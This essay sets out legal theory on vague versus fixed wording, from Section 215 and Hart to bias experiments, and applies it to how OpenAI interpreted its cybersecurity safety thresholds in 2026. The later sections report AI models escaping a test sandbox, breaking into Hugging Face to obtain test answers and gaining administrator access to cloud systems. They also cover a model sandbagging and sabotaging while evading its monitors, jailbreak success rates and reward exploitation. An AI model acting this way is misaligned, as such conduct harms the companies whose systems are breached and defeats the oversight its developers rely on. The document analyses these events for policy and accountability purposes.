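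The act allowed six months to change systems before bulk collection had to end, and the ACLU asked the Second Circuit to halt the programme in the meantime. The U.S. government argued in its *Government Response to ACLU Motion* (2015) that Congress had permitted collection to continue during the transition. The court agreed in October 2015 and left the programme to end on schedule a month later. It also wrote, in a passage emptywheel quotes, that Congress had "endorsed our understanding" of relevance. A FISC judge had taken nearly the opposite view that June, disagreeing with the Second Circuit's analysis and allowing collection to resume. The new act did not define "relevant", so the dispute over the word's meaning remained unsettled after the programme ended.

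The Office of the Director of National Intelligence then published yearly figures for the new system.

| Year | Targets | Call records received | Records per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 42 | 151 million | 3.6 million |
| 2017 | 40 | 534 million | 13.4 million |
| 2018 | 11 | 434 million | 39.5 million |

These totals include duplicates, and two companies may each record the same call, so they overstate the number of separate calls. They are still far larger than the board's earlier illustration would suggest. If each target used one number and every number had 75 contacts, two hops from the 11 targets of 2018 would reach

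11 × 75 × 75 = 61,875 numbers.

The office counted about 19 million separate identifiers that year. Some targets probably used many numbers, and one call to a busy company's switchboard can connect a target to a great many strangers. The selection term limited where a request could begin, but not how many people's records it could bring in.

In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had obtained under the new system since 2015. Because of technical irregularities, phone companies had sent the agency some records it had no authority to receive, and it could not separate those from the rest. It stopped using the system in early 2019. That August the Director of National Intelligence confirmed the suspension to Congress, but asked lawmakers to renew the power permanently in case it became useful again.

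The oversight board reported in February 2020 that the new system had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Two contained information the FBI did not already have, and one of those led it to open an investigation.

Section 215 lapsed on 15 March 2020, after the House and Senate failed to agree on a renewal. For new investigations, the law went back to the much narrower 1998 version. The FBI could still use the lapsed power in investigations that began before then. When Congress renewed a separate surveillance power, Section 702, in April 2024, it did not bring Section 215 back.

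## When does open wording help, and when does it favour the reader's interest?

When Congress amended Section 215, it kept the elastic word "relevant" and added a list of requests that would not qualify. Many laws mix open and fixed wording like this. The usual defence of open wording is that lawmakers cannot foresee every case and that someone impartial will decide the hard ones later. The first reason also applies to developers who write AI safety frameworks, but the second usually does not, because they decide the hard cases themselves.

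### Why lawmakers leave words open

The philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of the "open texture" of language in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* (Hart, 1961), a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. His example is a rule that no vehicle may enter a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but roller skates share only some of a car's features, so whoever applies the rule to them has to choose whether the resemblance is close enough.

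A longer definition would settle some of these cases, but Hart did not think lawmakers should want a rule that settles all of them. Lawmakers cannot foresee every situation, so they have not fully decided what they want. The lawmakers who wrote the park rule chose quiet over cars and buses. They never considered a child's electric toy car, so they never chose between quiet and the child's pleasure. If they had defined a vehicle as anything with a motor, they would have banned the toy without thinking about it, which Hart describes as settling issues "in advance, but also in the dark".

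Developers can make the same argument for "significantly increases the risk", which would still cover a dangerous model that a fixed test had missed.

But in Hart's examples, an administrative body or a court has authority over what open wording requires. A legislature can set a general standard, such as a "fair rate" or a "safe system" of work, and leave an administrative body to specify what it requires of a particular industry, perhaps after an inquiry that hears arguments on both sides. Hart thought it might be best to postpone penalties until then, so that firms would not apply a vague standard themselves and discover afterwards that they had broken it. In negligence law, people first judge for themselves what care is reasonable, but a court can correct them, and its rulings make the standard more definite for later cases.

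Under both arrangements, an official decides what the open wording means. Hart writes that such wording leaves issues for "an informed, official choice". A developer deciding whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk is probably better informed than anyone outside the company, but its choice is not official, and nobody treats its past decisions as precedents.

Open wording still constrains an interested party to some extent. Hart notes that even a very general standard has indisputable cases, such as a price so high that it holds the public to ransom. If 2% of novices succeeded without Heron and 90% with it, nobody could honestly deny a significant increase. The developer's interest matters most when results fall between the clear cases, as the results of real trials have tended to do.

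The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes a more positive case for standards in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* (2011). He discusses a 1917 Ohio case about a law against driving faster than was "reasonable or proper". He argues that such a law guides drivers by directing them to work out what speed suits the road and traffic, and that it respects their intelligence as much as a fixed limit does. Similarly, a safety team told to look for "significant" uplift has to think about where a novice would get stuck, whereas a team with only a pass mark can stop once it has the score.

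In a later essay, *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, Waldron (2016) acknowledges that standards, which people apply to themselves before officials apply them, work worst where there is good reason to expect the two groups to disagree. Drivers and traffic judges share much the same experience of roads, and a driver gains little from speeding. A developer, however, may gain a great deal from an early release, and outsiders rarely see the evidence behind its decision.

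Timothy Endicott, another legal philosopher, denied that vague laws make the rule of law unattainable. Endicott (1997) argued in an Oxford doctoral thesis that judges have an independent duty to resolve disputes. On that view, a community can live with vague laws partly because someone has the job of settling disputes about them. Most safety frameworks give that job to the company's chief executive.

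### The cost of a rule and the cost of a standard

The economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the costs of rules and standards in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to use because people must predict how an official will apply them and the official must then decide what they require. The case for writing a rule is therefore stronger the more often people will use it.

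Suppose Heron's developer could replace "significantly increases" with a rule that fixes the baseline, the task, the number of attempts and the pass mark. Drafting the rule takes 500 hours. Each decision then takes 10 hours instead of 60, so the rule saves 50 hours a time and pays for itself after

500 ÷ 50 = 10 decisions.

If the developer releases four models a year, that takes two and a half years. If new abilities make the rule obsolete after one year, the developer has spent 500 hours to save 200. The year's work costs

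500 + 4 × 10 = 540 hours

under the rule, and only

4 × 60 = 240 hours

under the standard. This is the best economic argument for elastic thresholds, and it requires no bad faith from anyone.

The argument is weaker for an industry than for a single company. If twelve developers with four models each shared the rule, it would apply to 48 decisions in the one year it was in force and save 2,400 hours. Drafting it would still take 500 hours, or perhaps twice that if the companies disagreed.

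The figures so far also assume that the developer reads the standard impartially. Suppose instead that in one decision out of ten, the wish to release a model leads staff to decide a borderline case wrongly, and that each mistake costs the public the equivalent of 2,000 hours. The expected cost is

0.1 × 2,000 = 200 hours per decision,

or 800 hours a year, which raises the total for the standard from 240 to 1,040.

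Rules produce mistakes too, because they can catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. If F is the cost of drafting, n the number of decisions before the rule becomes obsolete, s the time saved per decision, b the expected cost per decision of biased readings under the standard, and m the expected cost per decision of mistakes under the rule, the rule is cheaper when

n × (s + b − m) > F.

With the figures above, m must be below 125 hours, so the rule is worth having if it gives the wrong answer in fewer than 6.25% of decisions.

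A developer could also keep the standard and pay for an independent reviewer. In the table, the reviewer spends 30 hours on each decision and reduces biased mistakes from 10% to 2%.

| Arrangement, over one year | Staff time | Expected cost of mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, read impartially | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| Standard, biased in 10% of decisions | 240 | 800 | 1,040 |
| Rule that is never wrong | 540 | 0 | 540 |
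| Rule that is wrong in 5% of decisions | 540 | 400 | 940 |
| Standard with independent review | 360 | 160 | 520 |

The reviewed standard has a slightly lower total than even a perfect rule. A timid reviewer who only halved the biased mistakes would bring the total to 760 hours, still below that of the imperfect rule. These numbers are invented, and assuming more hours per mistake would favour the perfect rule. But they show that the case for a standard depends heavily on who applies it.

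The figures also show why a developer might choose badly for everyone else. Its staff spend 240 hours under the unreviewed standard, less than under any alternative, while the public bears the 800 hours of expected mistakes. A developer that counted only its staff's hours would choose the unreviewed standard, which has the highest total in the table.

A self-interested developer can also exploit a rule. If the rule treats a model as dangerous once it scores 50%, the developer might adjust a model until it scores 49%, and nobody could accuse the developer of a breach. Equity is a branch of English and American law in which judges have traditionally used open moral language. *Behavioral Equity* (Feldman and Smith, 2013) connects equity with preventing opportunism, because an open standard makes loopholes in specific rules harder to exploit. A judge could say that a model scoring 49% is dangerous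 anyway. But this protection, too, works only if someone other than the person who found the loophole applies the standard.

### Principles with oversight

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply this theory most directly to AI in *From Principles to Rules*, and they favour starting with open wording. They consider whether regulators should give developers high-level principles, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, or specific rules, such as a prescribed test for dangerous capabilities. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they can become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that does not yet know what behaviour would best achieve its aim. Requirements can also fall between the two, and the right level of detail can differ between requirements.

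Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles and probably adding more rules over time. They also recommend that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply, and that governments urgently build their capacity to regulate. A framework that a company writes, interprets and enforces itself has the open wording they recommend but lacks the oversight.

Their recommendations rest on seven stated assumptions. Four support flexibility: the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, many safety practices are new, developers are best placed to improve those practices, and developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. Two concern regulators: they have little expertise and information, and they are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for it. For example, an inspector may see that Heron's refusals are too easy to get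 around but be unable to write a test that would catch every weak set of refusals. The last assumption is that developers' incentives do not match the public interest.

That last assumption is the main reason for the oversight. If developers' interests matched the public's, letting them decide what a principle required would do little harm. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if their assumptions are wrong. The assumption that regulators can judge adequacy seems the most likely to be wrong, because a regulator that sees only a company's own summary of its tests has little evidence to work with.

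Developers argue that measurement is still immature. Like Hart's argument, this is a good reason to decide later, but it is not a reason to let the interested party decide or keep its reasons private.

### How interest changes a reading

Experiments since the early 1990s suggest that when people would gain from one conclusion, they can read the same evidence differently without intending to cheat. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series of these studies. In the best known, pairs of students read the same file about a collision between a motorcycle and a car, based on a real Texas lawsuit for $100,000. One student played the injured motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement, with delay costing both money. Beforehand, each privately guessed what a judge had awarded and could earn a small bonus for a close guess. The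 motorcyclists' guesses averaged about $14,500 more than the drivers'.

The researchers then changed when the students learned their roles. When students knew their side before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. The files and the money at stake were the same, so the timing made the difference. Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the bias to how people evaluate information once they know which conclusion would suit them. Staff who know the launch date before they read a trial report are in the same position as the students who knew their side first.

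Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found a similar pattern in simulated bargaining where failure to agree led to a costly strike. Negotiators' views of a fair outcome were biased towards their own side, and the size of the bias strongly predicted how long the strikes lasted.

Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a study of real negotiators. Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* recounts that the researchers asked school board presidents and teachers' union heads across Pennsylvania which other districts were comparable to their own, since negotiators use such comparisons to argue about pay. The districts the unions named paid teachers about $700 a year more on average than those the boards named. "Comparable" is an elastic term, and choosing comparable districts is much like choosing the baseline in an uplift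 trial. The study was not an experiment, and some respondents may have answered tactically, but they were experienced people answering about their own districts.

*Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior* (Haisley and Weber, 2010) examined uncertainty as an excuse for selfishness. It used a dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, decides how much money another receives. Dictators could choose a fairly equal split or an unfair one, which gave the other person less and made that payment depend on a lottery. The lottery had a known 50% chance of paying out in some versions and unknown odds in others. People usually dislike unknown odds, but the dictators chose the unfair split more often when the odds were unknown and the other person bore the risk. An earlier version, *Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness* (Haisley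 and Weber, 2005), reported that dictators also estimated the lotteries with unknown odds to be worth more, even when they were paid for accurate estimates.

The evidence is mixed on whether ambiguity makes the problem worse. Muharam, in a bachelor's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, contrasts Haisley and Weber's result with work by Garcia, Massoni and Villeval (2018). In their charitable-giving experiment, people used uncertainty as an excuse to give less, and did so about as much when the odds were known as when they were unknown. The experiment was not a direct replication of Haisley and Weber's. If its result holds more widely, replacing "significant" with a stated probability might not remove the temptation to treat a risk to others as small.

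The study closest to legal interpretation is *Ambiguity About Ambiguity*, by Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani, which Blackman (2009) presented in *New Article*. The researchers gave nearly 1,000 law students statutes with disputed meanings. Students' answers strongly followed the policy they preferred when they were asked whether a text was ambiguous in their own view, but this bias disappeared when they were asked whether ordinary readers would disagree about the text. The students had no money at stake, so a policy preference was enough to change how clear a text seemed to them.

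These studies do not show that people always obey rules better than standards. Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms*, found that rules and standards affected compliance differently only when participants had information about social norms. A standard may therefore work quite well in an industry where people believe their peers take it seriously, but less well if developers believe their competitors do not.

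### What reduced the bias

In the lawsuit experiments, students who read about the bias before negotiating expected their opponents to show it, but their own judgments did not change. Asking them to write an essay arguing the other side's case did not help either. But when students were asked to list the weaknesses in their own case, only 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of pairs who did not make the list.

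Haisley and Weber found that the favourable view of ambiguity disappeared when dictators were held to attitudes they had stated earlier, before they had a reason to distort them. A developer that decides what a trial result would mean before seeing it uses the same method. In the study by Farnsworth and colleagues, asking people to predict whether others would disagree was enough to remove the bias, perhaps because it drew attention away from their own preferences.

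A duty to give reasons in public probably helps less than it might seem. Bicchieri and Mercier, in *Self-serving biases and public justifications in trust games*, discuss the hypothesis that people favour a self-serving norm when they can publicly justify it as reasonable, even if it is not the best one for everybody. If that is right, having to give reasons will discourage indefensible readings, but not the many defensible ones that a word like "significant" allows. A developer that wants to keep its launch date could publish a respectable argument that nine percentage points is insignificant.

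### From students to expert committees

Most of these participants were students playing for small sums, so the bias may differ in a panel deciding whether to release a model. It could be weaker because the panel's members know the science, they can challenge one another, and a serious mistake could ruin the company's reputation or worse. It could be stronger because they have far more money at stake, they may all share the same interest, and their evidence is more complicated than a file about a road accident. The students also faced an opponent, whereas in many companies nobody on the panel has the job of arguing against release.

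Professional training can protect people from some kinds of bias. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Dan Kahan and colleagues gave statutory problems to judges, lawyers, law students and members of the public. The public's readings divided along cultural and political lines, while judges with different values largely agreed, so experts may not behave like the students in Farnsworth's survey. But the judges had no personal stake in the answers, and they divided much as the public did on non-legal questions, such as the risks of climate change. Their profession also has long-established methods for reading statutes, while biosecurity specialists have no comparable tradition for deciding when uplift is "significant".

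The Pennsylvania negotiators resemble a company's leadership more closely, since they had both experience and a stake in the outcome, and their judgments still differed in the direction of their interests. The studies don't show how often a release panel would misread a borderline result. The 10% in the worked example could be far too high or too low, and only a record of real decisions, including those against release, could improve the estimate.

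## How did OpenAI apply its cybersecurity thresholds in 2026?

OpenAI's cybersecurity decisions in 2026 provide evidence that experiments with students cannot, because outsiders could compare what the company did with its published framework. In February, OpenAI read a safeguard requirement more narrowly than its critics did and released a coding model on that basis. In July, critics argued that an unreleased model had crossed the framework's highest threshold, and OpenAI did not say whether it agreed. In September, the company announced that another model, Astra, had crossed that threshold. It released Astra two days later.

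### What High and Critical mean in cybersecurity

Under the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems with fairly good defences, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws, meaning those a real attacker could use. The words "reasonably", "relevant" and "existing" are all elastic. The cybersecurity threshold gives no date for "existing", whereas the biology threshold has a baseline of 2021. If last year's models had already removed a bottleneck, OpenAI could therefore say that it no longer exists.

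A model reaches Critical if it can do either of these things:

- find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention;
- "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

To meet the condition about exploits, a model must succeed in many systems and at every level of severity. The condition about strategies has neither requirement, so a model might meet it by breaking into a few well-defended systems in a new way.

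A High model needs tighter security and protection against misuse before release. For a Critical model, as in biology, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified suitable safeguards.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The model passed three of OpenAI's tests, which covered hacking puzzles, attacks on web applications, and multi-step operations in simulated networks. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It applied the High safeguards against misuse anyway, because it could not rule out that the model had High capability.

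The model completed 12 of the 15 simulated network scenarios, and its predecessor completed 8. A scenario counted as completed if the model succeeded once in 16 tries. OpenAI had decided that the predecessor was not consistent enough to be rated High. On the web test, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, the new model scored 90% and the predecessor 87%. The test had 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so the gap was about three successes out of 102 attempts.

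The dispute was about what else High required. For "large-scale internal deployment", the instruction in the safeguards column is to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging their research. The first danger in the risk column is that hackers could use the model to carry out more attacks, and the second is that the model itself could get past the sandboxes (isolated environments) and monitoring that OpenAI uses to control it. The description of the second danger begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a serious attack, without human direction.

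The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, read the safeguards column of OpenAI's safety framework literally. On that reading, OpenAI had to protect against misalignment because GPT-5.3-Codex had High cyber capability. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the case under the heading "Evading the rules". OpenAI applied the risk column's condition to the safeguards column too. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy.

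OpenAI's reading makes practical sense, because the column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines" and a safeguard is of little use if the model cannot create the risk. But the column states other conditions explicitly. The line on misalignment applies only to large-scale internal deployment and the line on misuse only to external deployment, and neither mentions autonomy.

The framework's table of research categories, which are abilities OpenAI studies but does not yet formally track, contains evidence for both sides. Its entry on long-range autonomy proposes requiring a misalignment safeguards report "if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories". Taken alone, that would cover every High model, including those that are High only in biology, although the biology row never mentions misalignment. The neighbouring entries suggest a narrower meaning, because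 they describe what OpenAI will do once it has found the relevant ability. The entry on models that undermine their safeguards, for instance, refers to "the discovered capability". On that reading, OpenAI would have to produce a report only when a model both has long-range autonomy and is High or Critical in a Tracked Category.

This supports OpenAI's account of how the two abilities fit together. But if autonomy plus any High capability already calls for a misalignment report, the separate line in the cybersecurity row adds little unless it also covers models without autonomy. Otherwise, it at most turns a "potential response" into a firm requirement.

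An appendix is even harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists claims that a developer can use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. One of them is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which tests showing that the model cannot act autonomously would support. Under OpenAI's reading, a model without autonomy needs no such safeguards in cybersecurity, so OpenAI would never need to make that claim there. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI must address misalignment in every High model, and proving that the model cannot act alone is one way to do so.

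The Midas Project's reading therefore fits the text better, though OpenAI's is not absurd. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary from 2025, also described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, ten months before the launch that prompted the dispute.

### Who had to prove what about autonomy

The reading matters mostly because it determines who bears the burden of proof. If every High model needs safeguards against misalignment, OpenAI has to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacks autonomy. If only autonomous models need them, OpenAI can omit the safeguards until it finds evidence of autonomy.

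OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, so it could not have shown much about whether the model had this ability. It wrote that it did "not yet have evidence" that the model had the autonomy required. OpenAI went without safeguards for autonomy because it had not established that the ability was present, although in the same document it had adopted safeguards for hacking because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

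The evidence was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model and found that it kept making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI took the model's results on the simulated networks as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular ran separately. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert behaviour, but the model was better than GPT-5.2 at sabotaging AI research when told to, scoring 0.88 out of 1 compared with 0.75. Apollo warned that such gains weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on what a model cannot do. However, its tests used short tasks and did not measure whether the model could hide the sabotage from realistic monitoring.

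OpenAI monitored the model's internal use, but only after the fact. It conceded that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. It also said the monitoring suggested a low propensity for misalignment.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the exchange that followed. An OpenAI spokesperson said proxy tests had shown no long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the launch. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote after reading the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI said it was confident it had complied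 with SB 53, under which California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. The state's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its interpretation, which outsiders could otherwise only guess. But it released the interpretation alongside the model that benefited from it. A company that finds an ambiguity while preparing a launch can follow the stricter meaning for that model and rewrite the text before the next one. OpenAI followed the more convenient meaning and promised to make it explicit in a future version of the text.

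### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Some of them got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left its production safeguards off to measure their full ability. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and classed as High. Another was a more capable research prototype, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the prototype was the main driver of the intrusion.

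Four days after the disclosure, Nolan (*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026) quoted several critics who thought the prototype had crossed the Critical threshold. Calvin said it looked "awfully like" it had. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought it had on "a plain reading", because the system had worked independently over a weekend, tried different lines of attack and combined several zero-days. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

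Johnston also found the most room for doubt in the exploit condition's requirement of zero-days "of all severity levels". It was unclear whether the flaws used in the breach included the most severe kind, such as those that give an attacker deep control of an operating system. The word "many" is another obstacle, because one intrusion involves only a handful of systems, and a site that hosts AI models may not be a "critical system". The incident alone does not establish that the prototype met this condition.

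The critics have a stronger case on the condition about strategies, which does not contain those words. OpenAI had set the models a hacking test, and the models themselves chose to look for the answers at Hugging Face. The strategy seems to count as "novel", even though human hackers also combine stolen passwords with unknown flaws, because the framework's risk column gives "novel zero-days" as an example of what makes an operation novel, and OpenAI confirmed that its models had used one. The company also wrote that the incident showed advanced models could find and exploit "novel attack paths in real-world systems". Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion, so the company had working defences, but no definition in the framework settles whether they were strong enough to count as "hardened".

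OpenAI's framework treats any one measurement of a model's ability as a lower bound, so even a single success is meaningful evidence of what the model can do.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the threshold, and referred to an ongoing review. On 28 July it described the prototype as an internal research model it had never meant to release, and said it had deactivated and encrypted it. In August it said it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical. In September it called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, which implies that the prototype never received that label. OpenAI did not explain in either announcement which word in the threshold the prototype had failed to satisfy. Deactivating the prototype contained it more than a pause would have, but left outsiders with no precedent for judging the next model.

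The incident also revived the February dispute. A model that works on its own for days seems to have long-range autonomy, so OpenAI's narrower reading would now also require safeguards against misalignment. Johnston made this point to Nolan and asked where those safeguards were. OpenAI could answer that a test run is not "large-scale internal deployment", another elastic phrase. It had made roughly the same distinction in its monitoring. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had concentrated on internal deployments and its biggest training runs, and had not covered every training or test run in which models used tools.

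That gap had serious consequences. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an OpenAI team had seen models reaching the internet from their sandbox in late May, and the evaluation continued despite an alert in June. Axios reported that the models also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. This is close to the danger described in the High row, in which a model escapes the controls OpenAI relies on to track every other risk. Only five months separated GPT-5.3-Codex, which had not demonstrated autonomy, from models that had shown a great deal of it, though the incident does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex could have done the same.

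### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI said Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. Axios reported that in a separate test on the same day, another internal model from Astra's family used material that earlier agents had left to create a new administrator credential.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI had concluded this the night before. On 1 September it stated that Astra did meet the threshold, and it released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

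The evidence for the designation came from benchmarks and expert-led tests. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra also found two unknown flaws during that test. In the expert-led tests, Astra found flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

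A strict reader could object that a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems. OpenAI's plain-language summary of the threshold also omits "all severity levels" and describes a model that works "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to satisfy than "without human intervention". For Astra, then, OpenAI read the threshold broadly and against its commercial interest, since the designation brought delays and extra duties. The same broad reading would make it harder to explain why the July prototype was rated only High.

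The framework's wording on Critical models compares with OpenAI's conduct as follows.

| The framework's wording | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| "Halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | Paused some training for two weeks and its largest planned run until 28 August; continued smaller training and any Astra work that met new security rules |
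| Extra safeguards during development for models that reach Critical or are forecast to | Isolated Astra's workloads, encrypted its files and monitored all its use of tools |
| "We expect to further update" the framework before any model reaches Critical | Announced a rewrite in August, then designated Astra under the 2025 text |
| Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release | Published results on refusals, decoy tests and monitoring |

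The two-week pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, and covered only models intended for release. OpenAI linked the pause to the Hugging Face incident, not to a Critical designation. OpenAI reported on 18 August that many Astra workloads were still on hold, while some training and testing continued because they already met the stricter rules. It restarted its largest run four days before it formally designated Astra as Critical.

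OpenAI did less than the phrase "halt further development" suggests, but it has a respectable defence. The halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and until September the company had found only that it could not rule this out. The halt also ends once OpenAI has "specified" suitable safeguards, even if it has not put them all in place. By mid-August, it had defined new security requirements and begun to implement them. On this reading, OpenAI might have met the condition for ending the halt before the duty to halt began. An outsider would struggle to prove a breach, because OpenAI decided both when to designate a model Critical and what the standard said.

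The slowdown still caused, in OpenAI's words, "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by about 20%.

OpenAI used the word "expect" about updating the framework, which expresses a forecast, so it broke no firm promise, but the forecast was wrong. In May OpenAI had still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. Axios reported that the rewrite began only when models were already approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI therefore released its first Critical model under a framework that describes safeguards for High models in detail but leaves those for Critical models to be specified later. OpenAI had also not yet provided the clarification promised in February.

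OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the February reading consistently. It says the framework requires safeguards for Astra's internal deployment because of the model's "cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". Astra met both of OpenAI's conditions, so this time the company had to provide safeguards under that reading.

### The evidence that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk

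On 1 September OpenAI set two aims for models as capable as Astra: to stop malicious users from getting dangerous help, and to detect and contain harmful actions by the model. It then concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The announcement gives test results but doesn't state a level that the safeguards had to reach.

Against malicious users, OpenAI tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. How reassuring that is depends on how often an attacker may try. If ten attempts were independent and each had an 8.5% chance, the probability of at least one success would be

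1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

Real attempts are not independent, and the figure covers only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also has filters that block dangerous answers and monitoring that can identify persistent users. It initially restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

In February, OpenAI had already judged the risk from GPT-5.3-Codex "sufficiently" minimized despite successful attacks on its safeguards. Testers hired to attack one of the model's filters found six universal jailbreaks, each of which worked on all six sample requests. The UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop one that succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI reached its judgment because it expected to detect people who used such jailbreaks and to fix the weaknesses. Astra's safeguards were clearly better than these, but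 an outsider can't tell from either decision what result would have stopped a launch.

OpenAI tested whether the models would take harmful actions themselves. It gave them very difficult or impossible hacking tasks and placed tempting decoys in the surrounding security systems, to see whether they would cheat as the models had in July. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the decoys in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

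A result of zero is encouraging but does not prove that the true rate is zero. If a model cheated 3% of the time, 100 tests would still find no cheating about one time in twenty. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how the decoy test related to Astra's training and to the July incident. It added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

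OpenAI reported that its second line of defence, monitoring, had weakened in one respect. The monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and Astra can control what it writes there better than Sol can. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed. These conditions were artificial, and Astra broke security rules less often than Sol overall. But the July incident had happened when a safeguard that OpenAI expected to work was switched off, so the strength of each layer matters.

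Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI argued that its production safeguards would have prevented that incident. If so, the main failure in July was the decision to run such capable models without those safeguards. A threshold for *release* would not have prevented that decision.

### Reports and regulators

OpenAI published its technical report on the breach on 26 August. Two independent research firms published reports the same day, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had named METR and Redwood Research as the organisations assessing its models' behaviour. According to The Next Web, OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their environment.

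European regulators have gone furthest in following up. Euronews reported on the case in October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) wrote in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the EU's AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also got into other companies' systems during tests, and that lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act reached that far. The prototype is an especially awkward case because it did most of the work in the incident, but Europe's reporting rules may not cover it.

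On 6 December the European Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission could open formal investigations that month, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

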